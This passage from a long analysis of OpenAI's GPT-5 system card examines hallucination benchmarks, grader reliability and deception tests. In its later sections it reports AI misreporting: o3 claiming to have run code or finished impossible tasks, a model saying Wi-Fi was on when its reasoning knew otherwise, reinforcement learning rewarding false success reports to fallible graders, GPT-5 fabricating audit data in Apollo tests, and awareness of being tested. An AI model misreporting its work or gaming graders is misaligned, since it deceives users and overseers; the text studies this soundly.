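By this estimate, GPT-5 thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per reply than o3, and GPT-5 main made about 38% fewer than GPT-4o. Both also made fewer correct claims, by about 6% for GPT-5 thinking and 13% for GPT-5 main. In ten average replies, GPT-5 main made about four fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and nine fewer correct ones.

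Part of GPT-5 main's improvement came from making fewer claims. If GPT-4o had made only 6.5 claims per reply at its own error rate, it would have made about 0.84 wrong claims instead of 1.01. That accounts for a bit over two-fifths of the drop in wrong claims per reply, and the lower error rate accounts for the rest. For GPT-5 thinking, making fewer claims explains only about a fifth of the drop.

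Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on how useful the missing claims were. If each correct claim earns a point and each wrong one loses *L* points, GPT-5 main scores higher than GPT-4o only when *L* is above about 2.4, and GPT-5 thinking scores higher than o3 when *L* is above about 0.6. But this scoring treats every correct claim as useful, and GPT-4o may have padded its replies with correct but unnecessary facts. OpenAI published nothing on whether users found GPT-5 main's replies less complete.

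GPT-5's shorter replies also lowered the share that contained a major error. Assuming major errors occur independently across claims, GPT-5 main would have made at least one in about 14% of its replies, rather than 11.6%, if its replies had contained as many claims as GPT-4o's. Shorter replies would then account for about 2 points of the 9-point drop from GPT-4o. The same adjustment raises GPT-5 thinking's rate only from 4.8% to about 5.6%.

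A similar calculation shows how much omitting the word "major" could matter. If errors of any size occurred independently across claims and every reply had the average number of claims, about 70% of o3's replies and 29% of GPT-5 thinking's would contain at least one error, a reduction of 58% rather than 80%. For GPT-4o and GPT-5 main, the shares would be 66% and 48%, a reduction of 27%. Real errors tend to cluster in replies on difficult subjects, so the true shares are probably lower, and the true reductions could be larger or smaller. The published data support the launch post's figures only for major errors.

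GPT-4o averaged about one wrong claim per reply, but only one reply in five had a major error. Either most of its errors were minor or a small number of bad replies contained many of them. The system card doesn't explain how OpenAI distinguished major errors from minor ones, and both figures in the launch post depend on that distinction.

### The grader and the 75% agreement

The grader agreed with human checkers 75% of the time, and OpenAI's review of the disagreements suggested that the grader caught more real errors than they did. This is believable, since *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI graders with a fact-checking tool agreed with the reference labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The researchers suggest that people tire and run short of time, and they cite earlier work in which an assertive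 tone skewed people's estimates of the number of errors in a reply. They also found that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Without the tool, GPT-4o's agreement with the reference labels rose from 63% to 78% when they changed only its prompt and the way they read its answers. OpenAI published the grading prompts for LongFact and FActScore, but not for the traffic test.

Checking claims from scratch is also hard, and people who search separately may find different pages, which could explain many of the disagreements. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), checking from scratch cost about $7.50 per claim. When the researchers gave two further annotators the passage behind the original judgment, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of a sample of 50 claims. Still, 75% agreement is not high for this kind of check. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal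 Generative Search* (2026), the AI judge Gemini 3 Flash agreed with two human annotators on 90% and 95% of claims, in samples balanced between supported and unsupported ones.

The rate at which an AI grader agrees with human checkers is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the claims are true. If 95% are true, a grader that passes every claim will agree with a perfect human checker 95% of the time and catch no errors. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that two annotators endorsed more than 99% of an AI judge's verdicts, but the researchers treat this as only a limited check because the labels were heavily skewed toward one category.

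By contrast, OpenAI's figure of 75% agreement between the grader and people looks too low for ordinary claims. Suppose OpenAI drew the claims at random from replies like GPT-4o's, where the grader marked about 13% as wrong. Even if people had rejected every one of those verdicts, that would explain only 13 of the 25 points of disagreement. For the other 12, people must have marked claims as false that the grader had passed. This is hard to reconcile with a grader that finds more errors than people do, unless the people raised a great many false alarms. The sample may have contained unusually many claims that the grader had flagged, or people may also have been able to answer "unsure". Either way, nobody can turn the 75% into a margin of error for the published rates.

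The accuracy of the advertised reductions depends mainly on whether the grader made the same mistakes on every model. If it missed the same share of each model's errors, the relative reductions would still be correct. If it missed nothing but wrongly flagged 3% of every model's true claims, the real claim-level error rates would be about 1.5% for GPT-5 thinking and 10% for o3, and OpenAI would have understated the gain. But a stronger model's remaining errors may be subtler and harder to catch. In an extreme case, if the grader caught all of o3's errors but only half of GPT-5 thinking's, the real rates would be 12.7% and 9.0%, a reduction of just 29%. Reporting agreement separately for each model would have helped to rule this out, but OpenAI did not do so.

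Inspecting the disagreements between people and the grader can't reveal errors that both missed. Browsing makes such misses more likely, because when a model repeats a mistake from a web page, the grader may find the same page and mark the claim correct. OpenAI did not name the grading model for this test either, so outsiders can't tell how closely it was related to the models it graded.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar grader in *When Rubrics Fail*. They planted single errors in health answers written by o3, then ran a checker that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. The checker flagged the planted error in about 78% of the 380 answers where ordinary scoring had missed it. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, though some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified the originals. OpenAI's grader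 may well be better, but the study shows that a web-based checker can be good at finding errors and still unreliable for counting them.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI withheld most of what an outsider would need to rerun or fully interpret the traffic test:

- the prompts, and how it selected them from ChatGPT's traffic
- the number of prompts and any error bars
- results by subject, language or length of conversation
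- the grader's instructions and its definition of a major error
- how often each model declined to answer

Privacy is a good reason to withhold real conversations, even anonymized ones, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the sample size. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the results. With only 100 replies per model, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 thinking and o3 would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The 9-point gap between GPT-5 main and GPT-4o would exceed its margin of error with about 130 replies per model, and OpenAI surely used more than that.

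The choice of prompts is the more serious gap. People ask ChatGPT to polish emails and write code as well as to explain tax rules, and a polished email or a piece of code may contain no factual claims. If OpenAI kept such replies in the test, they lower the response-level error rate without testing accuracy. The grading instructions for LongFact and FActScore include an example that splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims. If the traffic grader split text as finely, an average of seven or eight claims per reply would cover only a few sentences, so either many replies had little to check or the grader listed only some of the claims.

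Without a breakdown by subject, a user with a legal or medical question can't tell whether the average applies. GPT-5 could have produced the same averages by improving greatly on sports results and hardly at all on case law. The absolute rates also changed in a later rerun, which found errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 7.3% of its replies, according to AIgazine.

Outsiders had to use other tests. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported scores of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o on the Hallucination Leaderboard, a ranking by the company Vectara. The difference of 0.09 points is close to zero, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the leaderboard measures closed-domain errors in summaries and OpenAI's figures concern claims about the world.

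### Hallucinations in health conversations

OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate for health questions, using part of HealthBench, a benchmark it had published in May 2025. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that OpenAI wrote with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for what good replies should and shouldn't contain, and GPT-4.1 checks replies against them.

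HealthBench has two subsets. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which most models did badly at the time, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only the criteria with the strongest agreement among doctors. OpenAI measured hallucinations on examples that belong to both subsets, so they are difficult and at least two physicians have validated them. It then averaged the results on the criteria relevant to hallucination. OpenAI gives the following error rates.

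| Model | HealthBench Hard Hallucinations, error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 main | 3.6% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 3.8% |
| o1 | 11.1% |
| o4-mini | 11.9% |
| o3 | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% |

GPT-5 thinking's error rate is 88% lower than o3's, and GPT-5 main's is 77% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI did include o1 in this comparison, and o3's rate was only 1.8 percentage points higher than o1's. The other 9.5 points of the 11.3-point drop from o3 to GPT-5 thinking are therefore an improvement over o1 by this measure.

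The way the Hard set was selected probably favors GPT-5 somewhat, as SimpleQA's selection may have favored newer models. Its conversations were chosen because existing models had scored badly on them, and OpenAI's models at the time included o3 and GPT-4o. The system card doesn't give the number of examples. If there were a few hundred, 1.6% could mean a handful of failures.

GPT-5 main's result suggests that the hallucination rate measures something narrower than the quality of medical advice. On the whole of HealthBench Hard, o3 met more of the doctors' criteria, scoring 31.6% to GPT-5 main's 25.5%. Yet o3's hallucination rate was more than three times as high. GPT-5 main may have made fewer risky statements while leaving out more of what the doctors wanted, which would fit with it making fewer claims in the traffic test. This is only a guess, because the overall scores and the hallucination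 rates come from different sets of examples.

This kind of scoring also detects only the errors its criteria anticipate. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 500 HealthBench questions by scoring each original answer against a copy with one planted error. They counted how often the original scored higher, with ties worth half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench reached 0.599, and the most common outcome was a tie. Only three of the 13 types of error lowered the score in a majority of cases. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the criteria caught least often, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample of the planted errors agreed that these could change a patient's treatment.

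The study used HealthBench's full criteria, and the ones OpenAI chose for its hallucination measure may be better at catching false statements. But any fixed list of criteria has this limitation. For example, a reply could meet a criterion for recommending the right drug and warning about its side effects, even if it recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

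## GPT-5 thinking against o3 and against older models

In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 thinking made fewer errors than both o3 and GPT-4o. On OpenAI's other new test for GPT-5, which covers long factual answers, GPT-5 thinking had less than a fifth of o3's error rate. But with browsing off, the older GPT-4o was about as accurate as GPT-5 thinking on two of the three question sets, so on this test GPT-5 thinking mostly brought the error rate back down from o3's high level.

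### How OpenAI tested long answers

The prompts come from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, which call for detailed answers. Its Objects part covers specific things such as people and places, and its Concepts part covers broad ideas. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people.

OpenAI describes the marking in the GPT-5 system card and prints the grader's instructions in an appendix. The steps are:

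1. The tested model answers the prompt, with browsing either on or off.
2. o3 lists the factual claims in the answer that are relevant to the prompt. Each claim has to be a self-contained sentence, with names in place of pronouns. o3 lists repeated claims only once and skips anything that belongs to a story or poem.
3. OpenAI divides the list into batches of ten.
4. Another instance of o3 receives each batch, together with the prompt and the full answer. It searches the web, up to three times per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as evidence.
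5. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong.

The grader gets the full answer so that it can catch mistakes from the second step. Suppose an answer includes "The painter may have been born in Lyon," and o3 lists this as "The painter was born in Lyon." If the grader finds that she was born in Paris, this contradicts the listed claim but arguably not the answer, and under the grading instructions such cases don't count as errors. Hedging can therefore keep a claim from being counted as an error on this test, but the SimpleQA grader ignores hedging.

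OpenAI does not explain how it counts claims marked "unsure". If an answer has 50 claims, one false and four unsure, the error rate is 2% if unsure claims count as correct, 2.2% if OpenAI leaves them out and 10% if they count as errors. The choice could matter most for biographies of obscure people, where a web search may confirm or refute few claims.

When browsing is off, the grader also has to ignore any claim about what is available on the web, even a false one. This is reasonable, because a model that cannot search cannot check such a claim. But a model can then decline a question by saying that no reliable information exists online, and the grader will not count this as an error even if plenty exists.

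The measure also gives no credit for completeness. A biography with three correct facts scores better than one with 40 facts and a single mistake. OpenAI published the number of correct claims per reply for ordinary conversations but not for this test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard*, a harder test of long answers, that claim-based tests typically also report recall, because a model can look more accurate by making fewer and less informative claims.

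### Results on LongFact and FActScore

The table gives claim-level hallucination rates. OpenAI shows seven models with browsing off, but only the five reasoning models with browsing on.

| Model | Concepts, off | Objects, off | FActScore, off | Concepts, on | Objects, on | FActScore, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
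| GPT-5 thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | not shown | not shown | not shown |

o3's rate is between 5.4 and 6.5 times GPT-5 thinking's in all six comparisons, which fits OpenAI's claim of "over 5 times fewer factual errors". But o3 was an easy model to beat. With browsing on, it had the highest error rate of the five models on all three sets, higher even than the smaller o4-mini.

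In the card's text, OpenAI discusses only the reasoning models. The rows for GPT-5 main and GPT-4o come from matching the chart's values to the order of its legend. The same matching gives rates for o3 and GPT-5 thinking that agree with OpenAI's text. Even if the two rows were swapped, both fast models would still have rates far below o3's.

GPT-5 thinking's error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on LongFact-Concepts and 0.3 points higher on LongFact-Objects. Such small gaps could easily be noise, so the two models effectively tied on both benchmarks. On FActScore, GPT-5 thinking's rate was 1.9 points lower, a relative reduction of 34%. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or claims, but with about 1,000 independent claims per model, the FActScore gap would exceed its margin of error.

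GPT-5 thinking's improvement on FActScore depends heavily on which older model it is compared with. Its hallucination rate is 20.5 points lower than o3's but only 1.9 points lower than GPT-4o's, because o3's rate was 18.6 points higher than GPT-4o's. On the two LongFact sets, GPT-5 thinking's rate is also lower than o3's, but it is no lower than GPT-4o's.

GPT-5 main did not clearly improve on GPT-4o, the model it replaced. It tied with GPT-4o on LongFact and had a higher error rate on biographies, 6.9% compared with 5.6%. OpenAI does not comment on this result, which differs from its finding that GPT-5 main made fewer errors than GPT-4o in ordinary conversations.

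### Did the rise begin with o3?

The charts leave out o1, so they can't show whether o3 was the first reasoning model to do badly on long answers. The nearest evidence is from September 2024, when o1-preview made slightly fewer incorrect statements per reply than GPT-4o on the Open Ended Questions test. If the full o1 was similar, error rates on long answers rose with o3 and fell again with GPT-5. OpenAI could have settled this by adding o1 to the chart. Outsiders with access to o1 could approximate the test, since the prompt sets and grading instructions are public.

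Other companies' reasoning models also do worse on long answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than their non-reasoning counterparts on all six long-answer tests. QwQ gave more detail than its counterpart, but 38.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 51.4% for the counterpart. DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated more while giving less detail, so extra detail can't explain every such rise. OpenAI therefore achieved something by bringing a reasoning model down to GPT-4o's error rate, even where it did not set a new low.

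With browsing off, GPT-5 thinking-mini had the same FActScore error rate as GPT-5 thinking, and the even smaller nano version had about a third of o3's error rate. Small models generally know less, so these two more likely achieved this by learning to leave out or hedge facts they were unsure of than by knowing more. The same training may explain much of GPT-5 thinking's improvement over o3.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain o3's errors either. With browsing on, it got 4.5% of its claims about concepts wrong, five times GPT-4o's rate with browsing off. Browsing helped o3 much more on biographies, where its rate fell from 24.2% to 5.7%. o3 may have made more specific claims than GPT-4o, which would give the grader more to mark wrong, but without claim counts this is a guess.

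### A test with little room to improve

GPT-4o's good results on long answers are hard to reconcile with its results in ordinary conversations, where OpenAI measured a claim-level error rate almost three times GPT-5 thinking's. The two tests use different prompts and grading procedures, and GPT-4o could browse only in the conversations. Results for GPT-4o on LongFact with browsing on would help separate these explanations.

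One likely reason is that LongFact is too easy. Fan and colleagues treat it as close to saturated, partly because the GPT-5 models make errors in only about 1% of claims without browsing, and note that long-answer tests often use topics that the web covers extensively. GPT-4o's results suggest that LongFact was nearly saturated before GPT-5 came out. Such a test can detect a model as error-prone as o3, but can hardly measure improvement over one that already gets 99% of its claims right.

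Models have much more room for improvement on HalluHard. Its 950 starting questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model adds two follow-up questions to each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. Without web search, GPT-5 thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5 with thinking turned off. Both averages combine claim-level rates for the other three subjects with a response-level rate for programming.

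These rates measure something different from LongFact's, because HalluHard counts a true claim with a bad citation as a failure. Fan and colleagues did not test o3 or GPT-4o, so HalluHard can't show whether GPT-5 thinking improved on either. It does show that an error rate near 1% on LongFact is a poor guide to accuracy on specialist questions.

Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that an outside researcher found GPT-5 without internet access invented or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, though it still got 39% of them wrong. Together with the results from ordinary conversations, this suggests that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o where there was room to improve. But the fivefold reduction on long answers mostly reflects o3's poor performance.

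### o3 as the judge of its successor

o3 graded every answer on the long-answer test, including its own. A model may overlook its own mistakes because it finds them plausible. That would make o3's published error rate too low and GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was. The web searches reduce this risk, because the grader has to look for evidence.

A bias in GPT-5's favor is also possible. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a grader similar to o3, GPT-5 may have learned to write claims that such a grader accepts. OpenAI does not identify the graders it used in training, but it warns in the card's discussion of deception that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders.

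o3 also had a weakness that matters for a fact-checker. When OpenAI deliberately broke its browsing tools in another test, o3 gave deceptive replies 61% of the time. The grading instructions ask for links and excerpts, which would make an invented search easier to spot, but OpenAI does not report checking them. Its figure of 75% agreement with people applies to the grader for ordinary conversations. It gives no such figure for o3 on long answers.

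In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 short questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it matched human grading more closely than three other models, including GPT-5. Similar evidence for o3 as a grader would have made OpenAI's results easier to trust.

Fan and colleagues compared several automatic judges with two human annotators on more than 120 claims about research papers. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. An OpenAI judge with web search agreed with them 84.9% of the time, and SAFE, the checker originally built for LongFact, agreed 81.8% of the time. SAFE sees only short excerpts from search results, so it can miss evidence deeper in a page. LongFact's claims are easier to check than claims about research papers, and o3 may be a better judge. Even so, a small number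 of grading mistakes could distort error rates of around 1%.

If o3 wrongly marked 0.7% of true claims as false when grading, a model that made no errors would have a measured hallucination rate of 0.7%, the same as GPT-5 thinking's on LongFact-Concepts with browsing on. The rates near 1% may therefore consist largely of grading errors, which could hide real differences between GPT-5 thinking and GPT-4o.

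Absolute rates also depend on how strict the judge is. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 marked between 12.2% and 18.7% of claims as unsupported, depending on the subject, while two other judge models marked between 3.7% and 6.5%. GPT-5.2 mostly flagged claims for overstating the evidence. A stricter judge than o3 could have reported much higher rates for all seven models, but strictness alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 24.2% and 3.7%.

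### Why OpenAI compared GPT-5 thinking with o3

OpenAI says it compares each new model with its predecessor "to understand the progression of safety". The comparison helps o3 users see what will change when they switch.

OpenAI said GPT-5 was "significantly less likely to hallucinate than our previous models", as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*. The hallucination results in the GPT-5 system card don't support that claim for older models in general, because they all omit GPT-4.5, which had hallucinated less than o3 on both SimpleQA and PersonQA. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4.5 for signed-in users, along with GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Someone who had chosen GPT-4.5 for its factual knowledge could not tell from the card whether GPT-5 was more reliable.

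For health questions, the choice of baseline made much less difference, since GPT-5 thinking's hallucination rate was at least 85% lower than those of o3, o1 and GPT-4o.

### The missing PersonQA result

PersonQA showed o3's increase in hallucinations over o1 most clearly, so it would have been a natural way to check whether GPT-5 had reversed that increase, but the GPT-5 system card does not mention it. For short questions, OpenAI reports only SimpleQA, on which GPT-5 thinking did slightly better than o3.

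OpenAI was still using PersonQA the month it released GPT-5. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published that month for two models whose weights anyone can download, reports PersonQA results for both models and for o4-mini. OpenAI did not explain why it left the test out for GPT-5. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares August and October versions of GPT-5, uses SimpleQA to measure hallucinations.

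In the gpt-oss results, o4-mini's PersonQA hallucination rate was 36.1%, down from 48% in April. Its accuracy hardly changed, so its non-answers apparently rose from 16% to 28%. OpenAI may have updated o4-mini to decline more often, or changed the test. Either change could also have lowered o3's rate, so o3's April figure of 33% may not have been the right baseline by August.

GPT-5 thinking would have needed a PersonQA hallucination rate below o3-mini's 15% to set a new low among the models OpenAI had tested without browsing. A rate of 17%, for example, would have been half of o3's but still slightly above o1's latest figure of 16%.

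FActScore is the closest substitute for PersonQA, since it also asks about people. GPT-5 thinking's large improvement over o3 there suggests that it no longer has much of o3's trouble with facts about people. But a model writing a biography can choose facts it knows, while PersonQA asks for a particular fact, and GPT-5 may still guess often when it can't choose. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues told models to answer only when confident. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

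### Training GPT-5 to admit failure

The clearest evidence that OpenAI fixed a problem with o3 concerns deception, the company's term for a model's false claims about its own work, such as o3's claim that it had run code on a laptop. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes made such claims.

OpenAI traces some of this behavior to reinforcement learning. If a model cannot complete a task but says that it has, a fallible grader may reward it. Suppose the reward is 1 and the model receives it with probability *q*. The expected reward for a false report is then *q*, which is never worse than honesty if admitting failure earns nothing. If admitting failure earns *r*, a false report has a higher expected reward only when *q* is greater than *r*. The training tasks must be impossible, or the model could collect *r* by giving up on tasks it could have done.

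OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking in roughly this way. It set the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks covered three kinds of situation in which earlier reasoning models had often been deceptive:

- programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access or a job too large to finish
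- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or made return errors
- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that was not there

The launch post gives an example of the intended change, in which a user asks the model to turn on a computer's Wi-Fi with a particular program and report when it is on. Before the new training, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the program did not exist and that it should explain this, but it replied that the Wi-Fi was on. After the training, the model checked its environment, found no access to the Wi-Fi hardware, and replied that it could not do the task.

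### Results of the deception tests

OpenAI compared o3 and GPT-5 thinking on four tests and in a sample of real conversations. For AbstentionBench, a higher score is better.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with obstacles, deception rate | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools, deception rate | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images, deception rate | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, recall | 44% | 53% |
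| ChatGPT replies flagged for deception | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

GPT-5 thinking's deception rate was 64% lower than o3's on the programming tasks, 82% lower with broken browsing tools and 90% lower with missing images. On the programming tasks, it was less deceptive for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. OpenAI did not publish comparable results for o3's predecessor, o1, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5 thinking was also more honest than o1.

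These three tests closely resemble the training. For the missing-image test, OpenAI took questions about scientific charts from CharXiv, a public benchmark, and removed the charts. The training also included questions about missing images. A large gain shows that GPT-5 thinking learned what OpenAI trained it to do, but is weaker evidence that the model will be honest in unfamiliar situations.

AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built, is further from GPT-5's training. It tests whether a model declines questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. GPT-5 thinking had a recall of 53%, meaning it declined only about half of the questions it should have. The share of these questions wrongly answered fell from 56% to 47%, a relative reduction of only 16%. Recall doesn't measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered, so a model that declined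 everything would score 100%.

The drop in replies flagged as deceptive is the best evidence that the training helped in actual use. OpenAI had a monitor read the chains of thought behind a large, representative set of ChatGPT conversations. On an internal set of examples, an estimated 81% of the replies the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If it also flags some honest replies in real traffic, the improvement may be larger than the published rates suggest. For example, if it caught 84% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5 thinking, a reduction of 71% rather than the published 56%.

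The monitor could also miss deception if GPT-5 thinking's chain of thought revealed less than o3's. OpenAI's later tests, added to the card in April 2026, suggest that it didn't, because a monitor could on average infer more about GPT-5 thinking's behavior from its chain of thought than it could about o3's.

GPT-5 thinking did worse than o3 in one category of flagged replies, because it more often decided not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI says that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. OpenAI kept using the deception tests, but not PersonQA, for later models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports results on these tests and adds two more kinds of deceptive behavior.

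### Apollo's separate tests

Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deceptive actions before its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports an average deception rate of 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3 across 24 test environments. The testers designed these environments to provoke deception, so the rates don't predict how often it occurs in ordinary use, but they do support OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 is less deceptive than o3.

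The OpenAI card gives higher figures from Apollo, about 4% for GPT-5 thinking and 8% for o3. Apollo later adopted a stricter definition of deception for one environment, an impossible programming task, which cut the rate there from 57% to 2.1%. GPT-5 thinking's rate is about half of o3's in both sets of figures, but absolute rates can depend heavily on how deception is defined.

GPT-5 reported false data more often than o3 in one of Apollo's tests. The model had to take measurements and report them to an auditor, and honest figures would lead regulators to shut the organization down. When its instructions strongly emphasized a goal, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3. Without that emphasis, the rates were 3% for GPT-5 and zero for o3. In one case, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and gave a temperature for it.

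Apollo also found that in 14% of samples GPT-5 reasoned that it was being tested for honesty or other ethical behavior. Apollo says it can't rule out that GPT-5 therefore behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. But in most individual environments, it found no significant link between this awareness and whether GPT-5 acted deceptively.

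## GPT-5 on short questions: knowing, guessing and declining to answer

The GPT-5 system card does not include PersonQA, so SimpleQA was its only test of short factual questions. OpenAI ran seven models on SimpleQA with browsing off and published two rates for each model. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (all questions) | Non-answers | Error rate among attempted answers | Guessing rate |
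|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5 thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% | 93% |

From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, the hallucination rate fell by 6 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms, which OpenAI calls a slight improvement. Only 1 of those points came from higher accuracy, and that gain could be chance. The other 5 came from GPT-5 thinking declining to answer more often. GPT-5 main's hallucination rate was 5 points lower than GPT-4o's, with 2 points from higher accuracy and 3 from more non-answers. These reductions are far smaller than those OpenAI advertised for ordinary conversations and long answers.

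The small model changed the most. GPT-5 thinking-mini hallucinated on 26% of the questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini, a relative reduction of 65%, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. It declined to answer more than half of the questions, and tended to decline those it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had declined as many questions at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%, compared with thinking-mini's 22%.

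Even so, more than half of the answers that thinking-mini gave were wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −4 per hundred questions, so it should have declined more often. GPT-5 thinking scores 15 and o3 scores 8.

The published SimpleQA rates are shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes SimpleQA in the card as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers, which would make these calculations wrong. The September 2025 post in which Kalai and colleagues explained their research for OpenAI's website also gives the rate of non-answers for the two small models. Thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. For o4-mini, the figures were 1%, 24% and 75%. Both sets add up to 100%, as shares of all questions should. OpenAI described PersonQA in the same way, so its rates are more likely to be shares of all questions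 too.

The larger model may guess so much more than the smaller one because, as the post suggests, a small model can more easily identify questions it can't answer. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained the smaller models harder to decline. The card's figures fit either explanation.

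### GPT-4.5 and o1 as baselines

The table omits GPT-4.5, whose results at its February launch were better than those of GPT-5 thinking. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 37.1%. That is 7.5 more correct answers per hundred questions than GPT-5 thinking and about 3 fewer wrong ones, so GPT-4.5 scores higher under any penalty for wrong answers. Its guessing rate was also higher, at 99%. A model with GPT-4.5's accuracy and GPT-5 thinking's guessing rate would have hallucinated on about 33% of the questions.

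The two sets of figures are six months apart, and other models' scores rose in the meantime. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 49% for o3 and 20% for o4-mini in April, then 54% and 24% in August. GPT-4o went from 38% to 44%. A rise of 4 to 6 points in all three looks more like a change in the prompt or the grading than an update to each model.

Such a change wouldn't help GPT-5 thinking in a comparison with GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5's score would presumably have risen too. If the models alone had changed, GPT-4.5's February figures would still stand. Either way, GPT-4.5 could very probably recall more of these facts. Its hallucination rate was also 3 points lower, but that advantage is less certain because it is smaller than the shifts in the other models' scores.

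The comparison with o1 is more useful for judging whether GPT-5 only reversed an earlier rise in hallucinations. On SimpleQA, o1 hallucinated on 44% of the questions, o3 on 51% in April, and GPT-5 thinking on 40% in August. The 40% may be a new low for OpenAI's full-size reasoning models, but the April and August results may not be comparable, because o3's own rate fell from 51% to 46% between the two reports. If a change in the test caused that drop, GPT-5 thinking would have scored about 45% in April, roughly the same as o1. If OpenAI had improved o3 instead, GPT-5 thinking was about 4 points better than o1. Rerunning o1 in August would have shown which explanation was right.

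### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated the default ChatGPT model, by then known as GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. An addendum to the system card compared the updated model with the August 15 version. SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI had reported the same figures for GPT-4o in August, so on this test the update erased the default model's entire lead over GPT-4o within two months. The changes are small, and because the figures are rounded, the actual rise in the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points. But with 4,326 questions, a 3-point rise is probably not due to chance.

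OpenAI didn't comment on the rise. The update was meant to improve replies in mental health conversations, and the share of acceptable replies on a difficult set of these went from 27% to 93%. Claims made at launch can stop being true after a model is updated, even if its name stays the same.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

The post summarizes *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by Kalai and three colleagues on why models give false answers when they could decline. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. The researchers argue that pretraining creates the errors and that the usual way of marking tests then discourages developers from removing them.

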